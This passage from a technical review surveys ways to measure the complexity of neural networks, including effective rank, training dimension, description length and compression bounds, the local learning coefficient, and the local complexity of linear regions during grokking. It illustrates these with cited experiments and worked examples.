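Across 33 pretrained models, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.74 for representation dimension and +0.49 for effective rank. The best representations thus tended to combine a low dimension with a high effective rank. Similarly, as a vision transformer trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, became more accurate, its effective rank rose and its dimension fell. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that a good representation compresses the images onto a surface of few dimensions but spreads this surface over many directions, so that different images stay apart. The correlation for effective rank is weaker partly because effective rank cannot exceed the number of units in a layer, and the models differ in width.

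Either quantity can be used to choose among training runs without using labels. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of the run chosen with each quantity, for each of three self-supervised methods.

| Method | Accuracy of all runs | Run with highest effective rank | Run with lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1% | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| DINO | 48.4–69.1% | 63.6% | 65.5% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% |

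Effective rank did best on VICReg, whose training objective itself rewards spreading the activations over many directions.

Supervised classifiers also tend to be more accurate when their activations vary along more linear directions. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measured this using the participation ratio of the activations in 52 ImageNet classifiers. The participation ratio of the final representation had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of weights. More accurate networks also tended to have a lower participation ratio in the final representation relative to the first.

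This seems to contradict Huh and colleagues, but they compared versions of the same network with different numbers of linear layers, while Yadav compared different architectures. Whether low rank goes with good generalization therefore depends on which networks one compares. Yadav also argues that the link is causal, because adding noise to the representations lowered accuracy. But noise also destroys information, so the change in geometry may not have caused the drop. Removing the directions with the last 5% of the variance changed accuracy by 0.03 points on average, which suggests that those directions mattered little.

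### Riemannian dimension

Correlations across published models cannot establish that few directions lead to good generalization. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, take a theoretical route and prove a bound for fully connected networks. In simplified form, it is

test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/n) · Σ (d_l + d_{l−1}) · D_{l−1} )

Here n is the number of training examples, d_l is the width of layer l, and D_{l−1} is the effective dimension of the activations entering that layer. This dimension is a smooth count of directions that ignores very weak ones, so it can be close to zero. The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The sum approximates the Riemannian dimension, which is the precise form of the complexity.

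With 50,000 examples, three layers that each have 1,000 inputs and outputs, and the same D for every layer, the right-hand side is √(0.12·D). This is about 0.35 for D = 1 and 11 for D = 1,000. A value of 11 is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1.

In the experiments, Riemannian dimension fell as the networks grew, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero. This could explain why adding weights need not hurt generalization. However, the theorem uses the whole data distribution unless the activations meet an extra condition, in which case the training sample is enough. Li and Xu leave open when that condition holds.

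### Training in a random subspace

Training dimension measures how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with an example in which 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. A search that starts at a random point and moves only along ten random directions can almost surely reach a solution, but nine directions are not enough.

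For a network with D weights, the procedure restricts training to

θ = θ₀ + P·z

where θ₀ contains the random initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and training changes only the d numbers in z. The researchers repeat this with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one. They avoided a threshold of 100% because tiny differences in accuracy then changed the result a great deal.

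| Task | Network | Weights | Training dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
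| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |

Among 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the training dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the task. Memorizing shuffled labels took about 250 times as many directions as learning the real ones, or 3.8 directions per label. The threshold for shuffled labels was 90% accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict random labels for new images.

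Training dimension also depends on the architecture. Li and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The training dimension of a fully connected network did not change, because it treats all pixels alike. A convolutional network relies on related pixels being close together, and its training dimension rose almost fivefold. Each trained network can be stored as two random seeds and the numbers in z, so training dimension also appears in compression bounds on generalization.

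The analogy with the ten conditions is exact only when the solutions form a flat, unlimited set. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define the dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability 1. Under this definition, any bounded set has the maximum dimension, D, because a random plane of lower dimension might miss it. This is true even of a solid ball, in which one can move a little in every direction. Araya and colleagues therefore propose versions that allow a small chance of missing or count near-solutions. The 90% threshold already counts near-solutions.

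The measured dimension also depends on the starting point, θ₀. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) sets θ₀ to the weights of a language model already trained on large amounts of text. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 directions to reach 90% of full performance at recognizing paraphrases, and the smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896. These numbers come from a variant of the method that lets the size of the change differ between layers. They measure how much the pretrained model has to change, not how complex the resulting function is.

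The number can also be low without pretraining. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that, for networks that learn to solve a physics equation, ten random directions were enough to reach the loss of the full network, though training took longer.

### Reasoning chains that are easier to learn

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, kept the model fixed and changed the form of the training answers. They trained Google's Gemma-3 models on school mathematics problems with 14 kinds of solution, including bare answers, short explanations, long explanations and Python programs. They used LoRA instead of random directions. LoRA adds to each chosen weight matrix a product of two thin trainable matrices. They looked for the smallest number of trainable weights that reached a set training accuracy.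 These weight counts are in the millions and are not comparable with the counts of random directions above.

The model with 4 billion weights needed 1.5 million trainable weights when its solutions were programs that a Python interpreter then ran, 3.9 million when they were short explanations, and 5.2 billion when they were bare answers. The last figure exceeds the size of the model because two full-size factors contain more numbers than the matrix they modify. Across the 14 formats, the rank correlation between a low training dimension and high accuracy on new problems was 0.93 for this model and 0.75 for a model with 1 billion weights. Accuracy correlated less strongly with how predictable the solutions were to the model before training (0.82 and 0.63) and with their length (0.31 and 0.24).

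When half of the short explanations led to wrong answers, the required number rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion and average accuracy fell from 33% to 21%. The best format also depended on the task. On a set of puzzles that included rotating cubes and continuing number sequences, bare answers had the lowest training dimension and the highest accuracy of four formats.

The correlations changed little when Prasad and colleagues lowered the accuracy threshold. But all formats had to reach the same threshold, so a format that makes correct answers hard to learn needs more weights to reach it, almost by definition. Part of the correlation therefore reflects a link between accuracy on training problems and accuracy on new ones.

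### What rescaling a neuron changes

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged but can change the effective rank of the weights. Suppose two units each copy a different input, so that the incoming weight matrix has singular values 1 and 1. Rescaling the first unit by a factor of 10 changes them to 10 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.36. A factor of 1,000 brings it close to 1. A low effective rank of the weights is therefore not evidence that the function is simple.

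Hidden activations have the same problem. If the two units have activations (1, 1) on one input and (1, 0) on another, the effective rank of the similarity table that Huh and colleagues use is 1.52. Multiplying the first unit's activations by 10 gives (10, 1) and (10, 0), which lowers the effective rank to 1.02. Huh and colleagues accordingly make claims only about the simplicity of the activations, not of the function.

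Stretching one coordinate of a surface can change its estimated dimension, even though its true dimension stays the same. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that a large enough stretch reduces the measured dimension of a finite sample to one, as nearly happened with the brightened digits. Penalties on the squared weights discourage uneven scaling, so comparisons between networks trained in the same way can still be informative.

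Training dimension does not have this problem, because rescaling a trained network does not change how hard the task was to learn. But it is a property of a task, architecture, starting point and threshold together, so it cannot be used to score an individual function.

The effective rank and dimension of a network's outputs describe its function on the chosen inputs, but in a ten-class problem neither can exceed ten. The ordinary rank of the first layer's weights also gives some information about the function, and rescaling the weights doesn't change it. If this rank is 2, the network's output depends on only two weighted sums of the pixels. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) links simplicity bias to low rank in the weights, which it distinguishes from low rank in the activations.

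One can also define the rank of the function itself, for example as the maximum rank of its input Jacobian over all inputs. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) uses a notion of rank for piecewise linear functions. It shows that a penalty on the squared weights favours low-rank functions in infinitely deep networks, and gives results suggesting that the same holds at large finite depths. At a suitable depth, the learned function then has approximately the same rank as the target.

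## Description length of trained networks

Description length is the number of bits needed to encode a model and whatever the model fails to predict, whereas training dimension counts adjustable numbers. Under the minimum description length principle, a model is justified only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to send the model itself.

### The price of 50,000 labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but only the sender has the labels. Without a model, sending each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the whole list takes about 166,000 bits.

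If the sender and receiver already share a model that gives a label probability p, a standard code sends that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 takes 6.64 bits. The total over all labels is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, that classifiers minimize in training. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 on every image would encode the labels in 7,600 bits. This leaves about 158,000 bits to encode the model, enough for fewer than 5,000 weights at 32 bits each.

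Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, use the same counting argument as for strings to show that random labels can rarely be compressed much. A given code has at most a one in 1,024 chance of saving more than 11 bits on 50,000 random labels. A network that memorizes such labels must therefore take about as many bits to describe as the labels do.

### Three ways to pay for the model

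A two-part code sends the weights first and then the labels, encoded with the model:

length = bits for the weights + Σ −log₂ p(label | image)

At 32 bits per weight, describing a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as listing the labels directly. Rounding the weights or removing some of them shortens the description, as does encoding only the coordinates of a solution in a random subspace.

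The variational code goes back to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, who proposed in 1993 to keep networks simple by minimizing the description length of their weights. Most weights do not need 32 bits of precision, because the network works about as well if they move a little. The sender therefore describes a distribution β over weights instead of one exact setting. Both sides agree beforehand on a prior distribution α, and the cost is

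length = KL(β‖α) + average over β of Σ −log₂ p(label | image)

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from α in bits. It is smaller than the number of bits needed to send one exact draw from β, because any draw will do and the sender can use the choice of draw to carry part of another message. This is the bits-back argument. For a single weight with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, the divergence is 3.3 bits if the weight has to be 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 1.2 bits if a standard deviation of 0.025 is good enough. It is zero if the weight can keep its prior distribution.

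The prequential code never sends the weights at all. Blier and Ollivier used it on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first 10 labels without a model, for 33 bits.
2. Both sides train a network on these 10 labelled images, with the same random seed, so that they end up with the same network.
3. The sender uses this network to encode the next 10 labels, and the receiver uses it to decode them.
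4. Both sides train a new network on all 20 labels, use it for the next 20, and so on, doubling the number of labels each time up to 40,960. The last network encodes the remaining 9,040.

A poorly trained network predicts the early labels badly, and the extra bits needed to encode them account for the model's description length. Suppose the first 10,000 labels take 2 bits each, the next 10,000 take 1 bit each and the last 30,000 take half a bit each, for a total of 45,000 bits. If the final network could encode all 50,000 labels in 10,000 bits, its weights contain the other 35,000 bits of information about the labels.

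### From 428 million bits to 35,000

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on CIFAR-10. For the two-part codes, they took networks from other papers and counted only the weights, so those lengths are lower bounds.

| Code | Length in thousands of bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, network compressed for practical use | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
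| Two-part, random subspace | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 89.0 | 61.6% or 66.5% |
| Prequential | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential, with switching | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The paper gives both accuracies for the variational code in different places. The gap between the codes was wider on MNIST, where the prequential code was 4,100 bits long and the variational code was 22,200 or 24,100.

The method in the last row corrects a weakness of prequential coding. A large network trained on a few hundred images can assign high probability to wrong labels, and encoding the labels then takes more bits than using no model. The best network needed 5,000 labels before its total code length fell below that of the plain list, although it was already using fewer bits for each new label after 1,000. Switching to whichever of several models does best on each block of labels removes most of these extra early bits.

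The rows describe more than one network. The variational code did best with small networks, and the prequential code did best with a 13-layer convolutional network. Even so, the prequential network and the one stored at 32 bits per weight had nearly the same accuracy, while their description lengths differ by a factor of more than 9,000. Each length is only an upper limit on the shortest possible description, so a long description under one code does not show that a network is complex, because a better code might shorten it.

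It is odd that the variational code performs poorly, because variational training directly minimizes its length. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimization may fall short or that treating the weights as independent may be too crude, but they leave the question open. Classical theory doesn't explain the result either. For well-behaved models with d parameters, the codes should have about the same length for large n, with the model adding about (d/2)·log₂ n bits. The 428 million bits correspond to about 13 million weights, for which this formula gives about 100 million bits, so these networks are far from well-behaved in this sense.

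### How a short description limits the error

A short description also gives a guarantee about new data. Take a network chosen before anyone has seen the n training examples. By a standard inequality, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). A trained network is not chosen beforehand, so the guarantee has to hold for every network that training might produce. We can achieve this by dividing the permitted failure probability δ among all the networks, giving each network h a share P(h)·δ, where the P(h) add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nε²) = P(h)·δ and solving for ε gives

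true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If a network's description takes C bits, we can give the network a share P(h) of about 2^(−C), slightly less because the description also has to mark its own end. Then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. For 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and C = 9,800 bits, the last term of the bound is 0.26, so the true error is at most 26 percentage points above the training error. For C = 166,000 bits, the length of the plain list of labels, the term exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

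Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, used a tighter formula of the same kind. They trained networks in a random subspace, rounded each coordinate to one of a few learned values, and gave the common values shorter codes. Their CIFAR-10 network had 3,500 coordinates with seven possible values each, which gives a size of about 9,800 bits. The bounds below hold with 95% confidence.

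| Data | Bound on the error | Bound with pretraining on other images | Error of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | – | 99.9% |

The best earlier bound for CIFAR-10 under the same conditions was 89.9%. With pretraining, only the change from the pretrained weights counts, as it did for training dimension.

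The bounds respond to structure in the data as a complexity measure should. With shuffled labels, the bounds were 100% for every subspace dimension. A convolutional network was more compressible than a fully connected one on normal images, but less compressible when the pixels were shuffled.

The bound falls much lower, to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, if one first trains on part of the data and then describes only the change made with the rest. But the best choice was to make no change at all, so the bound only measures how well a finished network does on held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such bounds do not explain generalization, because all the learning happens before the description length is counted.

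Their method also improves the two-part code by encoding the weights more efficiently. The best network compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 8.6 kilobytes (about 70,000 bits), including the description of the network itself. Blier and Ollivier had concluded that two-part codes could not compress these labels. The new result beats Blier and Ollivier's variational code but not their prequential code.

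A bound of 58.2% is loose, and it applies to the compressed network, not to the more accurate one that people would use. A network that no one has managed to compress may still generalize well. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the prior, which was Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to simplicity as an explanation.

### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct next token a probability close to zero, and the tokens in a text are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves the first problem by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on any token is then at most about 19 bits. The paper avoids the second problem by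 treating whole documents as the independent examples.

There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be extremely compressible. The researchers trained the thin matrices of LoRA inside a random subspace and obtained the first language-model bounds better than random guessing, including for models with over 800 million weights. Larger models had better bounds. However, the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

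In a follow-up, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents, with an inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. This made ordinary rounding of the weights sufficient, and the bounds now covered LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that writes fluent text. A rough calculation shows why. At 2 bits per weight, the model takes 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens and a loss that can vary by 18 bits, the last term of the bound is

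18 · √(140 billion · ln 2 / 2.4 trillion) ≈ 3.6 bits per token

Random guessing among 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits per token. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of description length to data size, which is small even though the description is enormous.

This bound is weaker because it covers only new continuations of the contexts in the training text, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model cannot do well by memorizing the one it saw. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity also had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) continues this work with weights rounded to 4 bits.

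### The local learning coefficient

If rounding the weights of a network does little harm, its description can be short. The local learning coefficient makes this precise. It measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed rise in loss, ε, goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

Here λ is the coefficient, and m is an integer with a smaller effect. Specifying weights to the necessary precision takes log₂(total volume / V(ε)) bits, which grows as λ·log₂(1/ε).

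Suppose the loss is w² for a single weight w between −1 and 1. The loss stays below ε = 0.0001 on an interval of length 0.02, and specifying that interval takes log₂(2/0.02) ≈ 6.6 bits. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 0.2 and takes 3.3 bits. The coefficients of log₂(1/ε) are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds no bits.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that there is a two-part code whose model description has length λ·log n plus smaller terms. This replaces the classical length of (d/2)·log n, and λ can be far below d/2 when many combinations of weights are redundant. The theorem assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, with no probability too close to zero, and it holds in the limit of many examples.

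They then tested the link on Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, and recorded the number of levels at that point. To estimate λ, they took a random walk through weights near the trained solution and multiplied the average rise in loss by a constant. Over a large range of checkpoints, the recorded number of levels rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

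The fit is impressive, but it supports the theory less than it seems to. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the experiment found one for the number of levels itself. The two quantities in the fit also both rise during training, and any two measures that do so would correlate. Plotting the critical number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. Other kinds of compression gave less tidy results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the relation levelled off late in the training of the largest model, and adding noise of a fixed size gave no simple pattern.

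The estimates depend on the settings of the random walk, and no one knows the true coefficient of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues present the estimates' agreement with compressibility partly as a check on the estimator.

### When a complex feature pays for itself

A two-part code also suggests when a network should rely on one input feature over another. The number of bits needed to describe the model is fixed, while the number needed to encode the labels grows with the number of labels. Suppose a model that uses a simple feature takes 100 bits to describe and then needs 0.6 bits per label, while a model that uses a complex feature takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.2 bits per label. The total is shorter with the simple model below 1,000/0.4 = 2,500 labels and with the complex model above that.

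Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch at the predicted point. The networks had to tell small digits from large ones in a version of MNIST where each picture contained up to three cues: the shape of the digit, its colour, and a small watermark at the edge. The colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks were informative, but a network had to memorize many patterns to use them.

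To measure the description length of each cue, the researchers shuffled the other cues so that only that one could predict the label, trained networks on growing amounts of this data, and computed the model's prequential description length. They then trained new networks on the original data and looked for the amount of data at which the networks began to rely more on one cue than on the other. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to digit shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and the theory predicts that they need more data to switch to watermarks when the set of watermarks is larger. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch because it covers only models that use a single cue.

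More data can therefore help or hurt. It first moved networks from colour to shape, the preferred cue, but later from shape to watermarks, a cue that stops working if the watermarks change. With a moderate amount of data, the bias towards short descriptions kept the networks from relying on watermarks.

The description lengths were calculated from the learning curves of the same kind of network, so the experiment shows that how fast networks learn each cue alone predicts which one they use when both are present. It does not show that description lengths measured in some other way would predict this too.

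### Training for a short description

Researchers can also make a short description length the goal of training instead of measuring it afterward. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) minimized the bits needed to encode a network plus the bits needed to encode its data. They described each network by its units and connections and wrote every weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1, written as 1/10, has a shorter code than the smaller weight 0.02234, written as 1117/50,000. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights would penalize 0.02234 less.

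The tasks were small artificial languages, such as strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. For each language, the researchers had a recurrent network that predicts the next symbol perfectly. They started an evolutionary search from this network with each objective. The table shows how far the final loss was above the best possible value on an almost complete set of test strings.

| Language | Description length | Penalty on absolute weights | Penalty on squared weights | No penalty |
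|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Two kinds of matched brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The description-length objective kept the perfect network or found a smaller one that was nearly as good. In toy English, the description shrank from 870 bits to 414. Under the other objectives, the networks grew and began to overfit the training data. Some of the large gaps depend on a correction for several networks that gave a correct symbol zero probability, which would otherwise make the loss infinite.

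Much of the advantage came from control over the architecture. When the search could change only the weights, all the methods ended within 0.2% of the optimum on the a's and b's. Because every search started from a solution, the experiment shows which objectives preserve a good network, but not which ones help to find one.

Gradient descent cannot minimize this objective because the code length jumps when a weight changes slightly, so it has no useful slope. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001, for example, changes the fraction to be encoded from 1/10 to 1001/10,000. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) instead uses a variational objective for transformers, based on codes that are optimal in the limit.

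### Smallest weights and shortest programs

Practitioners usually penalize the size of the weights, which the fractions above make look like a poor substitute for description length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks the two nearly coincide. If K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, and one takes the minimum over all networks in the class that compute f, then

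min Σ|w|^p / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The ratio of the two sides goes to 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. The theorem holds for any p of at least 1, including the sum of squares (p = 2), under these conditions:

- The network is a transformer that applies the same block again and again, with a working memory that grows by one position per step, so that it can carry out any computation.
- Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies within a fixed range, while the activations are exact fractions.
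- Attention picks the highest-scoring positions outright instead of taking a smooth average.
- The function turns strings into strings, and some program computes it and halts on every input.
- The network may be as wide as necessary, and it must compute f exactly.

The proof relies mostly on fixed precision, which makes each nonzero weight add at least 1 to the left-hand side. Minimizing the sum therefore comes close to minimizing the number of nonzero weights. The value of each nonzero weight carries little information, but its position in a large matrix carries about log₂ K(f) bits. One half of the proof describes a network by listing these positions. For the other half, Musat encodes the shortest program in the positions of nonzero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it.

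Even a program of a million bits is far from the limit. The formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights for a program of that length, but the construction in the proof uses about 376,000 to store it. A better construction might need fewer, but this does not follow from the theorem.

It also concerns only the smallest possible weights. The weights that training finds may be much larger, and their size then gives only an upper limit on the complexity of the function. So the result does not contradict the ResNet18 experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues, in which the networks with smaller weights had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Musat also asked whether random weights favour short programs, as they favour simple truth tables in ordinary networks, and got a partial negative result. As these networks grow wider, independently drawn weights either almost never have a small norm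 or almost always give a network that outputs nothing.

### Function, weights or learning procedure

Musat's minimum is a property of the function alone, because it is taken over every network that computes that function. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it cannot be computed in general. The description lengths that people can compute all depend on something besides the function.

The length of the first part of a two-part code depends on the weights and how they are encoded. Rescaling a ReLU unit can turn a weight that is a short fraction into a long one without changing any output. A code that lists the units of a layer in order also uses bits to specify their order, which does not affect the function. For 40 units, this wastes log₂(40!) ≈ 159 bits. The length of the second part depends only on the network's probabilities for the training labels, so it does not measure what the function does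 on other inputs.

The local learning coefficient is less sensitive to rescaling. Rescaling a unit multiplies the volume of near-optimal weights by a constant, which doesn't change how fast that volume shrinks. The estimate might still change, because the random walk stays within a certain distance of the trained weights. The coefficient also depends on the architecture, so the same function can have different coefficients in two kinds of network.

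Prequential length is a property of the learning procedure. Blier and Ollivier trained one architecture with and without data augmentation and batch normalization, a method of rescaling activations during training, and got clearly different lengths. Someone who has a finished network but not its training recipe cannot compute its prequential length. One could instead have the network label a set of images and measure how many bits a second learner needs to encode those labels. This would score the function on those images, but the score would be low for functions that suit the second learner, and a different learner could rank the same functions differently.

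## Complexity measures on networks that generalize late

Networks that learn functions of different complexity usually differ in other ways too, such as their size or their training labels. Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, removes most of these differences. The same network, trained on the same data, first computes a memorized function and later a general one, while its training accuracy stays near 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022.

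### Addition modulo a prime

The standard task is to add two numbers modulo a prime p, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by p. For p = 197, the answer to 155 + 88 is 243 − 197 = 46. The network trains on some of the p² possible sums and is tested on the rest. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the sums for p = 97, or 1,881 sums. The network fitted these within about 500 steps but stayed near chance on the other sums for thousands more. It needed 14,360 steps, on average over ten runs, to reach 99% test accuracy.

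Listing the 1,881 training answers takes 1,881 × log₂ 97 ≈ 12,400 bits, while a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder is very short. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this modular addition after grokking. It treats numbers as angles on a circle. With modulus 197, the numbers 155 and 88 become 155/197 and 88/197 of a full turn, which add up to one full turn plus 46/197 of another.

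A good complexity measure should decrease as a network goes from memorizing its training data to generalizing, and stay high in runs that never generalize. It is more useful if it falls before test accuracy rises and needs only the training data. It should also do more than track the size of the weights, because many grokking experiments use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights regardless of what the network has learned.

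### Boundaries that move away from the data

The total number of linear regions hardly changed when Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, but their density near the images can still change. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured this local complexity at about 1,000 points in most experiments. Around each point they did the following:

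1. They drew 25 random perpendicular directions and marked the 50 points at a small distance r from the centre, forwards and backwards along each direction. In most experiments r was 0.005.
2. They passed the 50 points through the network and counted, layer by layer, the units whose input was positive at some of the points and negative at others.

With two inputs, a centre at (1, 1) and r = 0.1, the four points could be (1.1, 1), (0.9, 1), (1, 1.1) and (1, 0.9). A unit with the input x₁ + x₂ − 2.05 has the values 0.05, −0.15, 0.05 and −0.15 at these points, so its boundary crosses the neighbourhood and it adds one to the count. A unit with the input x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is negative at all four points and adds nothing. The count is only approximate in deeper layers because the network distorts the neighbourhood, so r has to be small. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change any signs, so the count stays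 the same.

Local complexity usually fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. The second fall also occurred around random points. The researchers computed the boundaries between linear regions exactly on a plane through three MNIST training images. These boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, leaving large linear regions around the images.

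In many of these experiments, the late gain was in robustness to adversarial examples. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as high as on ordinary test images. The researchers made the examples with PGD, a gradient-based attack that is less effective when the function is nearly flat around the data, so part of the gain may reflect a weaker attack. But local complexity also fell during grokking on modular addition, where the gain was in ordinary test accuracy.

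Humayun and colleagues report that the second fall in local complexity always came before the late gain. However, the fall also occurred in networks trained on randomly labelled MNIST images, and it came later when there were more images to memorize. A fall in local complexity near the data therefore doesn't show that a network generalizes.

Batch normalization, which standard ResNets include, is also an exception to the "always" in their title. With it, late robustness either did not appear or came much later. The researchers show that batch normalization moves the boundaries towards the training data, but they have no theory of why the boundaries otherwise move away so late.

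### A formal definition of local complexity

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, turn the idea into a quantity they can prove theorems about. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which blurs the position of each boundary. The density at an input x is the amount of boundary per unit of volume in a very small ball around x, averaged over the noise. For a network with two-dimensional input, this is a length divided by an area. Local complexity (LC) is this density averaged over the data.

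To compute it, let z_i(x) be the signal that arrives at unit i, and ρ_i the bell curve of width σ around the unit's threshold. Then

LC ≈ Σ average of ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · ρ_i(z_i(x)) · 1[a path of active units leads from unit i to the output]

where the sum runs over all units, and the average over the data and the noise. A unit contributes most at inputs where its signal is steep and close to the threshold. For one input, a signal z(x) = x, a threshold of 0 and σ = 0.1, the density is 3.99 at x = 0 and 0.54 at x = 0.2.

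This definition depends on the size of σ relative to the weights. If we double the unit's incoming weight and threshold and halve its outgoing weight, the function stays the same, but the density at x = 0.2 falls from 0.54 to 0.003 because the same noise now blurs the boundary half as much. The count of sign changes does not depend on the scale of the weights.

The first main result concerns total variation, TV, which here means the average norm of the input gradient over the data. In simplified form,

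TV ≤ C/(L·c) · (LC + small terms)

Here L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and C is the largest factor by which the layers after any given layer can magnify a change in their input. The function is therefore flat near the data if few boundaries lie there and the later layers are not too steep. The bound needs C because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes the function ten times steeper without moving any boundary.

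The second result links local complexity to the local rank of each layer, LR_l, which is the average rank of the Jacobian of the layer's signals with respect to the input:

LC ≤ n₀ · C_bias · C_grad · Σ √LR_l

where n₀ is the number of inputs, C_bias is 1/(σ√(2π)) and C_grad is the steepest gradient of any unit. If the local rank drops from 100 to 25 in every layer, the bound halves. A network that keeps only a few directions of its input thus has few boundaries near the data, as long as its gradients stay moderate.

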